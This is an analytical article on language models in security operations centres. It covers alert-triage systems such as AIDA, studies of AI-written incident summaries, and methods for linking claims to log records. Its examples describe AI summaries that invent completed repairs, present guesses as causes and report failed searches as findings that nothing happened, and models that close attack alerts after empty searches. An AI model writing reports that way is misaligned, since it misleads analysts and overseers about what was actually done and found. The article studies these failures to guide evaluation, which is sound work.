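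Four of the five approaches ran fewer searches that returned records before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Direct-Prompt showed no difference. A SOC that checks only how many searches an AI tool ran would miss this, because the total includes searches that returned nothing.

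### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct these habits. It divides the work between three roles played by a language model and one piece of ordinary software:

1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor, which contains no language model, runs each search and writes the outcome to a shared record called the ledger. It marks whether the search found records, found none or failed. Later steps can add entries to the ledger but can't overwrite old ones.
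3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the ledger entries behind it. If it has used up its five searches, it must propose a verdict from what it has.
4. The Adversary, also a language model, sees the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal and for missing information that could change it.
5. The Judge, a third use of the model, makes the final decision or names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a limit of three. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To close, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing.

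In one example, the alert concerned a successful login to a mail account. The Strategist found seven such logins in three minutes and proposed that they were an attack. The Adversary objected that the ledger showed no failed logins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert. The harmless explanation was likely but not proven, because an intruder with a stolen password on a machine inside the network could have left the same records.

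AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while Direct-Prompt missed 91. AIDA sent 230 alerts to analysts, of which 218 came from the attack and 12 were harmless, and closed the other 1,017. The 230 alerts were 18.4% of the total, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier approaches. AIDA ran an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert, compared with 2.3 before escalating one.

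#### Where the improvement came from

The debate between the roles reduced false alarms but did not catch any attacks that the Strategist had missed. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had proposed to escalate. The later roles thus cut the false alarms from 43 to 12, while the number of missed attack alerts stayed at 7. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never triggered a second round.

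A smaller experiment on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone caught 50 attack alerts with 5 false alarms. The full system also caught 50, with 1 false alarm, and used more than five times as many tokens.

The drop in missed attacks is most likely due to the Strategist's instructions. The model is instructed that a lack of supporting events is not evidence that an alert is harmless, that wrongly closing an attack is much worse than a false alarm, and that traces of an attacker's tool in the alert itself are enough to escalate. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. They don't report running Direct-Prompt with the same instructions, so it is unclear how much adding these few sentences would have reduced AIDA's lead.

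A SOC could cheaply try Direct-Prompt first. It cost 1.6 cents per alert with GPT-4.1, against about 11 cents for AIDA, or roughly $160 and $1,090 a day for a SOC with 10,000 daily alerts. AIDA may still be worth the extra money where analysts are short of time, since fewer false alarms reach them. Its ledger is also useful because it stores most of what a later reader needs to reconstruct the investigation.

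AIDA's results also depended on the model. It did about as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only 5 of 54 attack alerts, and the extra rounds of investigation made 33 correct proposals incorrect while correcting 18 others. With GPT-OSS 120B, the extra rounds corrected seven proposals and made none incorrect.

### Two rules produced nearly all the attack alerts

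A weakness in the sample affects every score so far. A SIEM raises alerts according to detection rules, and two of these rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. One rule fires when a web server returns an error in the 400 range, such as "page not found", and the other fires when the same source causes many such errors.

A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. It would have missed 5 attack alerts, while AIDA missed 7 and raised 12 false alarms. The filter would work poorly on most networks, where broken links and mistyped addresses set off the same errors all day, but its result shows that a high score on this sample doesn't require a good investigation. A model that tended to treat web errors as scanning would do very well without searching for anything.

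The other five attack alerts are a better test, but a very small one. Three came from scanning for network services, and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights. AIDA caught one of the five. In three of its seven misses overall, the log lines matched those of harmless alerts except for the time and a process number, so it may have had little chance of catching them.

Counting by alert also makes the misses look worse than they might be in practice. A scan that tries hundreds of web addresses sets off many alerts, and an analyst who receives one of them can find the rest. Direct-Prompt missed 40 of the 126 alerts from one such scan (32%), but the 86 it escalated would probably have been enough to reveal the scan. A missed alert about administrator rights matters more, because there may be only one or two such alerts.

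Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second set of recorded logs with fewer and more varied attacks. Of the 337 alerts, 20 were attacks. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised 2 false alarms. It missed one because the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a larger scan. The search returned only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge both accepted that there was no other related activity. The second set comes from the same public collection as the first and still differs greatly from a live SOC.

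The transcripts are more informative than the headline rates because they show in detail how an investigation goes wrong. The pattern with empty searches is large and appears in most of the approaches. A SOC can't use these results to estimate how many attacks its own AI tool closes, because the 40% to 70% range comes from an older model and four days of mostly web scanning.

### Higher scores in other tests

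Other researchers have reported much lower miss rates. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases modelled on real incidents. They replayed the incidents in cloud accounts so that the agent had genuine logs to search. It recognised 461 of 475 attacks (97.1%) and missed 14. It also rejected 73.4% of the 319 false alarms but wrongly took the other 85 for attacks.

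Begimher and colleagues compare this with human analysts, who they say detect 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. The comparison is weak because the human figures come from unspecified "SOC operational data", not from analysts who worked on the same cases. It is also unclear how anyone could know the human detection rate, since an attack often stays undiscovered when an analyst wrongly closes the alert in live work. A fair comparison would give analysts the same 794 cases, the same tools and a realistic time limit.

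Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The rejection rates for the four types of incident imply that the agent rejected about 219 of the 319 false alarms, or 68.7%, which would put it just below the human range. Another table reports that 64.6% of attack investigations turned up at least three new findings and 68.4% at least five, which is impossible. The detection rate agrees with the breakdown by type, so there is less reason to doubt it. But the researchers were testing their own company's agent, and they don't name the model it runs on.

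The share of alerts that are real attacks also affects how many false alarms analysts receive for each one. Attacks made up 60% of SIR-Bench and 18% of ALERT-BENCH, but Wang and colleagues cite a study of a real SOC in which only one in 10,000 network alerts was a true attack. At that rate, an agent with SIR-Bench's 73.4% rejection rate would send analysts about 2,660 false alarms for each real attack. AIDA would send about 117, based on the rate in its main test.

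Models also do well when they are given the evidence. In Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues' *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), each alert came with a file of the relevant network traffic. GPT-5 recognised 52 of 55 attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 54. Both are newer than GPT-4.1, which could explain the difference from ALERT-BENCH. But GPT-4o-mini, which is older and smaller, recognised 47, although it also mistook 34 of the 80 harmless alerts for attacks. These results are consistent with the idea that models struggle mainly with finding evidence, but they don't settle it because the alerts differed from those in ALERT-BENCH.

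A SOC can fix the opening queries in advance so that the model doesn't choose every search. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) reports on a system that combined such queries with ones the model wrote, and allowed "uncertain" as a verdict. The models recognised 93% of malicious cases on average, and GPT-5-mini recognised all of them. Some models often used "uncertain" on harmless cases, which leaves work for analysts, but fewer than 1% of the runs on harmless cases ended in "malicious". Allowing "uncertain" seems sensible when the searches for an alert return nothing, because the model then doesn't have to call the alert harmless.

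Newer models are also better at searching. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a fixed set of opening queries returned enough evidence to establish 16.4% of the attacker actions that the logs could prove. GPT-6 Astra reached 80.3% when it had all the logs and could keep searching after those queries. The average for eleven models was 44.3%, though that includes tests in which the researchers had removed some of the logs. These figures measure how much evidence the models gathered, not how many alerts they wrongly closed, but even GPT-6 Astra lacked enough evidence for about a fifth of the provable actions.

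Few figures from live use are available. Elastic, which sells SIEM software, reports that AI triage in its own SOC was correct about 60% of the time when the agents could see only the current alert's context and the investigation records. If real attacks are rare there, as in most SOCs, nearly all of the errors must have been harmless alerts judged to be attacks, because there were too few attacks to miss. A SOC can therefore learn almost nothing about wrongly closed attacks from an overall accuracy figure, whether it is 60% or 99%. To find out about those, it has to reinvestigate a sample of its closed alerts.

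## What AI-written incident summaries leave out and get wrong

When an analyst investigates an alert, someone has to write a summary for the ticket, and many teams would gladly hand over that job. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The interviewees described incident reporting as tedious, and one added that the quality varies because analysts dislike the task. They tended to rank reporting among the most useful and most feasible jobs for a language model. One engineer was unsure at first whether AI-written report text would be good enough for customers, but later reported that the SOC had put it into production.

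*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed test of AI-written incident summaries, which Google ran. Eighteen of the company's security analysts judged, wrote and edited summaries of 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, when AI tools were unlikely to have contributed to the tickets. There were ten each of cloud intrusions, coin mining (using someone else's computer to earn cryptocurrency), exposed credentials, malware and phishing.

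The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, everything in each ticket except the final summary. This material was mostly comments that analysts had typed as they worked, with links to the evidence, so the model was summarising notes about the logs. If a note was wrong, a summary that repeated it would probably have passed as correct.

### What the analysts found

In the first part of the study, 15 analysts read tickets and were shown two unlabelled summaries of each, the human-written original and an AI version. They picked the better one and explained why. In 211 comparisons, they preferred the human summary 128 times (61%). They mentioned missing information in the AI summary 73 times (35%) and factual errors 89 times (42%).

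| Type of incident | Comparisons | Preferred the human summary | AI summary left something out | AI summary had a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 43 | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Coin mining | 43 | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Exposed credentials | 42 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Malware | 42 | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Phishing | 41 | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| All | 211 | 61% | 35% | 42% |

Malware stands out for omissions, and the difference is statistically significant. The differences in factual errors between types are small enough to be chance.

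The 42% is a share of comparisons, not of summaries. About four analysts looked at each incident, so one bad summary could count four times. The analysts were explaining a preference rather than checking every sentence, and may have passed over errors that didn't affect their choice. The researchers who sorted the explanations had no access to the tickets, so they couldn't check whether the analysts were right about the errors.

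Some omissions affected how serious an incident looked. One AI summary left out the fact that there was no evidence anyone had used an exposed key. Another lacked details of what was on a compromised machine. A reader would want both pieces of information when deciding whether to notify customers.

The prompt probably explains part of this. It asked for two or three sentences for a junior colleague, without technical words, code or dates. Malware cases often depend on file names and on which stage of an attack ran, so banning technical words is likely to harm those summaries most. The length limit explains less, because the AI summaries were longer than the human ones (a median of 349 characters against 264). Analysts complained 33 times that the AI version was too wordy. For example, it might include the fact that Google's security systems had detected the intrusion, which is obvious because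 a ticket exists.

### How the errors change the record

Some factual errors do limited damage. For example, one AI summary gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware, which would mostly waste the time of anyone who searched for it. Errors that change what the next reader does can do more damage.

AI summaries can include invented repairs, which can lead readers to skip work that still needs doing. One summary included the claim that a project's owner was working to improve security, which appeared nowhere in the ticket. Another included the false claim that the team was working with a manufacturer. The VM-7 summary includes the claim that the owner fixed the configuration, although none of the six records mentions an owner or a configuration. Anyone who believes it has little reason to check whether other machines have the same weakness.

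When a summary presents a guess as the cause, investigators may stop looking for the real one. One analyst objected that an AI summary had presented a guess about how a key leaked as the cause. After another analyst corrected a draft about a hacked machine, the new text said the cause was "most likely" a weak password, which left the question open. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), engineers who used AI reports on failed tests warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion could keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside.

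When an AI summary credits an action to the wrong person, it can also misreport whether the action happened. According to one AI summary, a support engineer immediately advised a user to change their credentials. In the ticket, a security analyst had recommended this to the support engineer, so the summary presented a recommendation as a completed step. If the engineer never passed the advice on, the user may still have the old password, and someone reading the summary would have no reason to check.

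The most serious example is a draft that listed "no action needed" as the reason a ticket was closed, when the reason in the closing note was a lack of supporting data. "No action needed" implies that somebody saw enough evidence to rule out a problem, whereas a lack of data leaves the question open. If the missing logs turn up later, only a reader who knows the ticket was closed for lack of data has a reason to look at them.

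This error is also hard to spot because both versions describe a closed ticket that nobody is working on. The VM-7 summary contains the same kind of error, in which a timed-out query is reported as a finding that no data were accessed.

The prompt may have contributed to some of these mistakes. Its instructions were to stick to facts and make no assumptions, but also to describe the incident's status or next steps and what people had done to resolve it, which a ticket doesn't always contain. One of the two sample summaries in the prompt also ended with "No further action was required." A model that imitates the form of an example could easily copy its ending too. Kramer and colleagues didn't test this, but a SOC could, with little effort, add a sample summary that ends with an unanswered question.

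General lists of summary errors only partly cover these cases. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in AI output, uses ten error types for summaries of financial texts. The support engineer case would be an "entity swap", and a made-up cause would be a "causal fabrication". The list has no separate type for replacing "unknown" with an answer. The closest is probably "unsupported inference", which also covers much less harmful guesses. Teams that count errors in their tickets would benefit from counting replaced unknowns separately.

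### Gaps in the human summaries

The human summaries were also incomplete. In 87 of the 211 comparisons (41%), analysts said the AI summary included relevant details, many of which were missing from the human summary. One human summary omitted that the attacker had got in through Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere, and had created several accounts.

Analysts reported factual errors in the human summaries much less often, 9 times (4%). In one case, the writer said a whole cluster of machines was compromised when only one machine was. Another analyst complained that a summary was full of hallucinations, apparently without realising that a person had written it.

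If people mostly leave things out and the model also makes things up, having the model draft and a person correct seems sensible. In the second part of the study, analysts edited 75 AI drafts and wrote 67 summaries from scratch. Two analysts who had not yet taken part then compared each edited draft with the original summary written at the time of the incident. In 150 comparisons, they preferred the edited draft 116 times (77%), preferred the original 17 times, and had no preference 17 times.

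This is good evidence that an edited draft can be better than what a SOC has on file, but weaker evidence that the AI caused the improvement. The people who wrote the originals were doing their normal work, possibly under time pressure, while the editors had instructions listing what a good summary contains. The 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch would have made a fairer comparison, since they were written under the same conditions as the edited drafts, but the two judges didn't compare those. The edited drafts were also about 30% longer than the originals, which gave them more room for the details that judges like.

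### The cost of checking a draft

Analysts reported correcting at least one factual error in 44 of the 75 drafts (59%). In 33 of them, they described the corrections as more than "a little". They changed a median of 27% of the text.

Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, and writing from scratch took 310. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), so it could be due to chance. In an earlier blog post about a similar tool, Google (2024) reported a much larger saving, with AI drafts cutting the time per summary by 51% in a sample of 300.

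The two results may be compatible. Analysts in the later study had to read an unfamiliar ticket first, and the researchers couldn't separate reading time from writing time. If reading took about 190 seconds in both groups, writing time fell from 120 seconds to 60, which is close to the earlier figure. But even an analyst who already knows the case has to check the draft, so time saved by skipping that check shouldn't count as a gain.

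The blog post was also more positive about quality. Google's security teams rated 50 AI summaries 10% higher than 50 human ones, and the company described the output of its final prompt as almost free of hallucinations. The post doesn't report whether the raters had read the tickets, and a rater who hadn't could mistake an invented repair for a useful detail.

Google found that the model made up most of the summary in one situation, when the ticket contained very little text. Its software now leaves people to summarize tickets of under 200 tokens. This rule is easy to copy and probably catches many cases in which the right summary is that nobody knows what happened.

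Of the 13 analysts who answered a survey after the editing task, seven preferred to edit AI drafts and five preferred to start from scratch. One explained that fixing a draft with invented facts takes longer than writing a new summary. Kramer and colleagues add that tired reviewers may let some errors through.

### Writing as a check on the investigation

One of the Google analysts valued writing summaries because the task "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case". It gave the analyst a chance to verify that the investigation had answered its original questions, that somebody had followed up each lead to a reasonable extent, and that the whole story made sense. Writing the summary also helped the analyst remember the case when someone asked about it months later.

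An AI draft can remove a check even when every word in it is true. An analyst who has to write a sentence about data access on VM-7 herself looks for the record to base it on, finds the timed-out query, and runs it again. If the draft already contains the sentence, she can find it plausible and move on without looking for the record.

Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about system failures, argues in Surfing Complexity's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026) that a model can do the drudgery of gathering material for an incident report but should not write the report. He considers AI-written reports more dangerous than AI-written code. Developers test code even if nobody reads it closely, and an engineer who asks a model for help during an outage soon finds out whether it worked. Incident reports have no such test, so a wrong one can go unnoticed indefinitely.

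The argument is strongest for complicated incidents. A phishing email that one employee reported and nobody opened leaves little to reflect on, and a SOC may handle dozens of those a day. The argument rests on practitioners' experience. Kramer and colleagues couldn't measure the effect because their analysts were summarising closed cases. A study could test it by giving analysts open cases, asking half to write the summary and half to edit an AI draft, and counting how often each group went back to the logs. For serious incidents, it is reasonable to have the model assemble the timeline and the list of actions, and the analyst write the cause, the impact and what remains unknown.

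### Tests from 2026

The Google results come from one company, one short prompt, and reviewers who hadn't worked on the cases. The model was small even for its time, and much better ones have come out since. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model on the same tickets, but several tests from 2026 are relevant to parts of it.

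Larger models seem to invent less when they have a clear text to work from. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on questions about biomedical papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2 and GPT-5 Nano had 7. Even with no errors in 75 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 4%. Incident tickets are also much less tidy than published papers, because an early comment may contradict a later one.

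The test closest to incident reporting had less encouraging results. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models the evidence from two phones and asked each model for a forensic report on each phone. They told the models to use only this evidence and to state where it was insufficient. They then split the six reports into single claims and checked each claim against the evidence.

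For the first phone, they had listed 27 facts that a report should contain, and all three models included all 27, in reports that had far more room than two or three sentences. But 13% of the claims by Qwen3-235B were unsupported or contradicted by the evidence, as were 23% of those by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 39% of those by Llama 3.1 8B.

The second phone was a deliberate stress test in which the rules allowed no reportable facts. The models still made 48 factual claims, of which 38 were unsupported and one contradicted the evidence. They tended to read too much into technical records. A dated file, for example, doesn't show who used the phone or why. The test was artificial, but incident responders often have to write up cases in which they found nothing.

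Across both phones, 167 of the 595 factual claims (28%) were unsupported or contradicted by the evidence, and only four of those were contradicted. A reviewer who only looks for conflicts with the logs would therefore miss nearly all of the problems. She also has to check whether the logs establish each claim, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement. The researchers' own first and second assessments differed on 118 of 612 passages.

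These percentages can't be compared directly with Google's 42%, because they count claims rather than summaries. If 13% of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, about 43% of summaries with four claims will contain at least one unsupported claim. The experiment is also limited because each model wrote only one report per phone, and none of the three is among the strongest models now available.

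#### Omissions that a better model won't fix

AI-written summaries leave out much more when the agent has to find the evidence itself. The Amazon agent in SIR-Bench recognised nearly all the attacks but reported only 41.9% of the findings that experts expected beyond what was in the alert, according to Begimher and colleagues. In the extreme case, which they call "alert parroting", an agent restates the alert and adds nothing.

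From April to June 2026, SANS ran a contest for AI investigation agents that required them to trace every finding to a specific piece of evidence. A judge who tried the winning agent on his own test disk reported that it identified 119 of 143 traces of compromise. That is impressive for an automatic tool, but it missed 24, and requiring a source for every finding does not reveal what an agent has missed.

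Some of these gaps arise because the facts never reach the model. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) examines missing facts in a system that searches logs and passes the results to a model. In one case, the search returned only the ten most frequent values in each field, so it left out an eleventh address that the attacker used. In another, raising the prompt limit from 20,000 to 60,000 characters increased the share of facts recovered from 27% to 98%. Because limits like these affect every model equally, a SOC that sees omissions in its summaries should check the limits before it pays for a better model.

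Reports filled in from a fixed template invent fewer events than free text from a language model, but they can leave out critical evidence. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) compared 200 reports on simulated attacks. The rate of invented events was 5.2% for reports that software filled in from a template and 21.4% for reports from a language model with no special safeguards. However, critical evidence was missing from the template reports at a rate of 22.5%. The exact figures deserve caution because the model dates from 2023 and the paper elsewhere counts 28% of the template's claims as unsupported, which is hard to reconcile with 5.2%.

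Automatic scoring can hide these omissions and errors. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests whether current models can identify the cause of a cloud failure from an incident report, and finds that they often omit technical details and make up plausible causes. In one example, users couldn't upload files because of a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that distributes traffic between servers. The model's answer gave the cause as a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". It still scored well because the usual measures count words shared with the correct answer, and both texts mentioned users and file uploads. Buyers therefore can't rely much on a vendor's accuracy figure for AI summaries unless they know whether a person compared the summaries with the evidence.

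## Tracing each statement in a summary to a log record

To compare a summary with the evidence, a reader needs to know which record each statement is based on. The VM-7 ticket holds only six records, so she can read them all. If a ticket has 40,000 log lines attached, few readers will search for the right one.

Evidence binding is a stored link from a statement to the exact source record said to support it. For example, the VM-7 summary's claim that the machine was disabled at 02:21 would link to L5. The link lets anyone look up the record in a few seconds, but it doesn't guarantee that the record supports the statement.

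### Identifying the record

Linking a statement to a log record requires an identifier that stays the same when the record moves to another system. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) describes software that creates such identifiers for rows in phone databases. The software hashes the phone's ID, the file path and the database name, keeps the first eight characters of the hash, and adds the table name and row number. For example, row 42 of the messages table in one WhatsApp database becomes 788492af_messages_42. When a language model extracts a name or an email address from a row, the row's identifier stays attached to the extracted item.

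In one of the paper's examples, a Snapchat row contains an email address that begins "heisenbergercarro", but in the model's cleaned-up version it begins "heisenbergcarro", with a confidence score of 10 out of 10. This may be a typing error in the paper, but an investigator with the row identifier can look up the right spelling. The identifier describes only where the row is, so the team still needs a hash of the contents to detect edits.

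Language models are unreliable at writing the links themselves. In the phone-forensics experiment by Das and colleagues, the reports on the first phone included every expected fact, but Gemini gave valid citations for 168 of the 189 claims that needed one, Qwen for 145 of 189, and Llama for none of 135. Some invalid citations may only have had the wrong format, while others may have pointed to evidence that didn't exist. Software can catch both kinds by rejecting any label that doesn't match a record in the ticket.

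### Correct answers without support

A statement is correct if it matches what happened, and supported if the available records establish it. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models give correct but unsupported answers. They took 64 cases from saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had been asked to list the inputs it relied on, using short labels such as "in-3". A separate table recorded which input each label stood for.

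In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing in-3. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, had to work out from the saved records where the account number had appeared earlier and which of those places the agent had cited. Sonnet answered that the agent had cited the bill, both with and without the table, but the records supported that answer only with the table. Without it, the answer was a plausible guess, because nothing in the records showed that in-3 was the bill.

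In 36 of the 64 cases, the table made no difference because the agent had listed no sources or no earlier record contained the value. In the other 28, the records were inconclusive without the table.

| Model and evidence | Supported answers | Justified "can't tell" | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no table | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with table | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
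| Luna, no table | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A test that counted only correct answers would have missed most of the table's effect. Across all 64 cases, the table raised the number of correct answers from Sonnet from 46 to 49, but raised the number justified by the supplied records from 26 to 49.

The guesses are not reliable enough to accept without checking. Sonnet got 22 of 26 right, but its four wrong guesses looked the same as the others, and Luna got only 12 of 21 right. Guessing is probably harder in a real SOC, where hundreds of log lines may contain the same address.

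Yun and colleagues also tried replacing the labels with random strings, which might have discouraged guessing. Without the table, Luna's unsupported answers fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26. Teams should therefore save the table with the ticket and include it in every export. Labels also apply only to a single run, so in-3 may stand for a bill in one investigation and a firewall log in the next.

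A simple program that searched the records for the exact value and looked up the labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table. When the table was missing, it reported that it couldn't tell in the 28 cases that needed it. The program scored perfectly partly because Yun and colleagues derived the reference answers by the same kind of matching. Still, the models had the same records, and each gave 15 unjustified answers out of 64 even with the table. A SOC should use a program like this to check whether a value occurs in a record or which record a label stands for.

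The experiment used one simulated bank and collected one answer per model for each case and version of the evidence. The researchers deliberately removed the tables, so the results don't measure how often real systems lose them.

### Why agreement between two models is not validation

Asking a second model can't establish a fact that is missing from the records both models read, even if their weaknesses are completely unrelated. In the runs without the table and with the original labels, Sonnet and Luna gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 of the 64 cases. Their agreement added no evidence, because neither had seen a record that linked the label to its source.

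Models also tend to make the same mistakes when the evidence is available. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers to a question and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with average error correlation ρ,

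effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the result is 1.4. The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how often the majority is right. On a second dataset, the three judges' majority vote was right 68% of the time, which was lower than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

The models came from three different companies, so getting a second opinion from another vendor's model may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same 6 of 46 difficult questions wrong. None of these tests used incident logs, where models could share more or fewer errors.

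A second model can be useful for finding disagreements, so a reviewer knows where to look first. Somebody still has to check the log record even when the models agree.

### Scoring a whole report

A score for the whole report can decide automatically whether a draft goes to an analyst. DeepFaith, the system by Phan and colleagues, works in five steps:

1. Software collects the evidence about an attack and turns it into text fields for the attack's stage, the main events, their times and the reason for the chosen response.
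2. A language model writes a report from these fields, with instructions to include nothing else.
3. The system splits the report into single claims and looks for a matching fact in the evidence for each.
4. It computes a faithfulness score, F = supported claims / all claims.
5. If F is below 0.8, the model writes the report again.

In simulated attacks on a test network, the average score was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the same language model without these safeguards. Reports from a fixed template scored 0.72. Asking the model to reason before writing, without the other safeguards, gave 0.75.

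Most of the improvement seems to come from the steps before the check. When Phan and colleagues switched off only checking and rewriting, the score was still 0.86. A SOC could therefore get much of the benefit by giving the model well-organised evidence and clear instructions. The rise from 0.86 to 0.92 is partly arithmetic, because replacing reports that score below 0.8 raises the average of that same score.

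A threshold of 0.8 lets some errors through. In the paper's worked example, a report passes with 0.83, the score a report would get if five of its six claims were supported. The formula also gives every claim the same weight, so a report with 20 claims would still score 0.95 if its one unsupported claim was that no customer data were accessed. It seems better to flag each unsupported claim to the analyst and use the average only to compare tools.

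### Checking the VM-7 summary

A reviewer can work out the same score for the VM-7 summary by hand.

| Claim | Relevant record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider logged in at 01:52 | L1: root login from an outside address at 01:52 | Supported |
| The machine was disabled at 02:21 | L5: VM-7 disabled at 02:21 | Supported |
| No data were accessed | L6: the query timed out | Unsupported |
| The owner has fixed the configuration | None | Unsupported |

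Two of the four claims are supported, so F = 2/4 = 0.5. The first verdict depends on how the reviewer reads "outsider". L1 supports the first claim if the word means someone connecting from an outside address. If it means someone from outside the organisation, L1 isn't enough, because an administrator working from home could leave the same record. Because the summary has only four claims, changing that one verdict would halve F to 0.25.

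Coverage is the fraction of material records that the summary mentions. L1 to L5 are all material because each records an event that a reader would want to know about. The summary mentions only L1 and L5, so coverage is 2/5 = 0.4. It omits the scheduled job, the downloaded file and the port scan, which matter most to whoever has to clean up, because a scheduled job can run again when the machine is back in service.

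L6 is not among the five because it records a failed search rather than an event on the machine. A reviewer could reasonably count it as material too, which would make coverage 2/6, or 0.33.

With DeepFaith's threshold, a score of 0.5 would send the summary back. If the model then deletes the two unsupported claims, F rises to 1.0 but coverage stays at 0.4. The new summary contains only a login and a shutdown, so a reader would not know that anyone had created a job, downloaded a file or scanned for open ports.

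### Omissions

Phan and colleagues report coverage, but the decision to rewrite depends only on faithfulness. According to *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025), early methods for checking long AI-written texts also mostly measured whether the stated facts were right, rather than whether any were missing.

*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measured how much explanations of decisions in Formula 1 races leave out. The timing data contain every relevant fact for each decision, such as when a driver stopped and for which tyres, so software can count the omissions. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported claims (0.89) but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts, and it ranked last when both measures were counted. In English, the same model covered 0.84 of the facts and ranked first among models without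 special training for the task. A SOC that works in several languages should therefore test its summaries in each language.

When Santillana told five models to include everything, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47. A more promising way to fix omissions is to tell the model exactly which facts are missing and have it revise the text. For VM-7, software could report that no statement links to L2, L3 or L4.

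This works only if someone has decided which records are material. Races have a fixed list of relevant facts, but an incident may involve thousands of log lines that don't belong in the summary. If the AI tool that wrote the summary also selected the material records, its blind spots affect both.

Software can also look for omissions without relying on links. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source text, for example "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much less probable a language model then finds the summary. The probability should drop more if the summary includes the fact. The tests used 160 summaries, half of which left out a chosen fact. Given one incomplete and one complete summary picked at random, the method would rank the incomplete one as more suspicious about 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared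 with 50% for guessing and 64% for the best existing method tested. Correcting for the effect of harmless rewording lowered the figure to about 60%. Someone must also choose the fact to test, so the method can't discover a missing fact that nobody thought of.

### When the evidence is another model's output

DeepFaith takes its evidence from two earlier systems by the same research group, not from raw logs. One estimates the stage of an attack and chooses a response, and the other picks out the events and times behind that choice. A report counts as faithful if it agrees with the systems' output, even where that output is wrong.

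In the paper's example, the first system gives a 78% probability that the attacker is moving from one machine to another. A report that states this movement as the current stage counts as supported. If the estimate is well calibrated, such statements would be wrong about 22% of the time, with no effect on the score. Phan and colleagues reduce this risk by passing the probability to the language model so it can word the report more cautiously. That doesn't help when the first system gives a wrong answer a high probability or leaves out an important event.

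The same can happen in an ordinary ticket. Suppose an AI triage tool had written "no sign of data access" in the VM-7 ticket after the query timed out. A second tool summarising the ticket could repeat the sentence, link it to the triage note and get full marks. The link has to lead to L6 itself. A link to a note or an earlier summary is still useful for tracing a mistake to its source, but it should be labelled as a link to derived text.

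### Claims that nothing happened

One reliable record is enough to establish that someone logged in at 01:52, but to establish that nobody accessed any data, the team needs records that would have captured every access.

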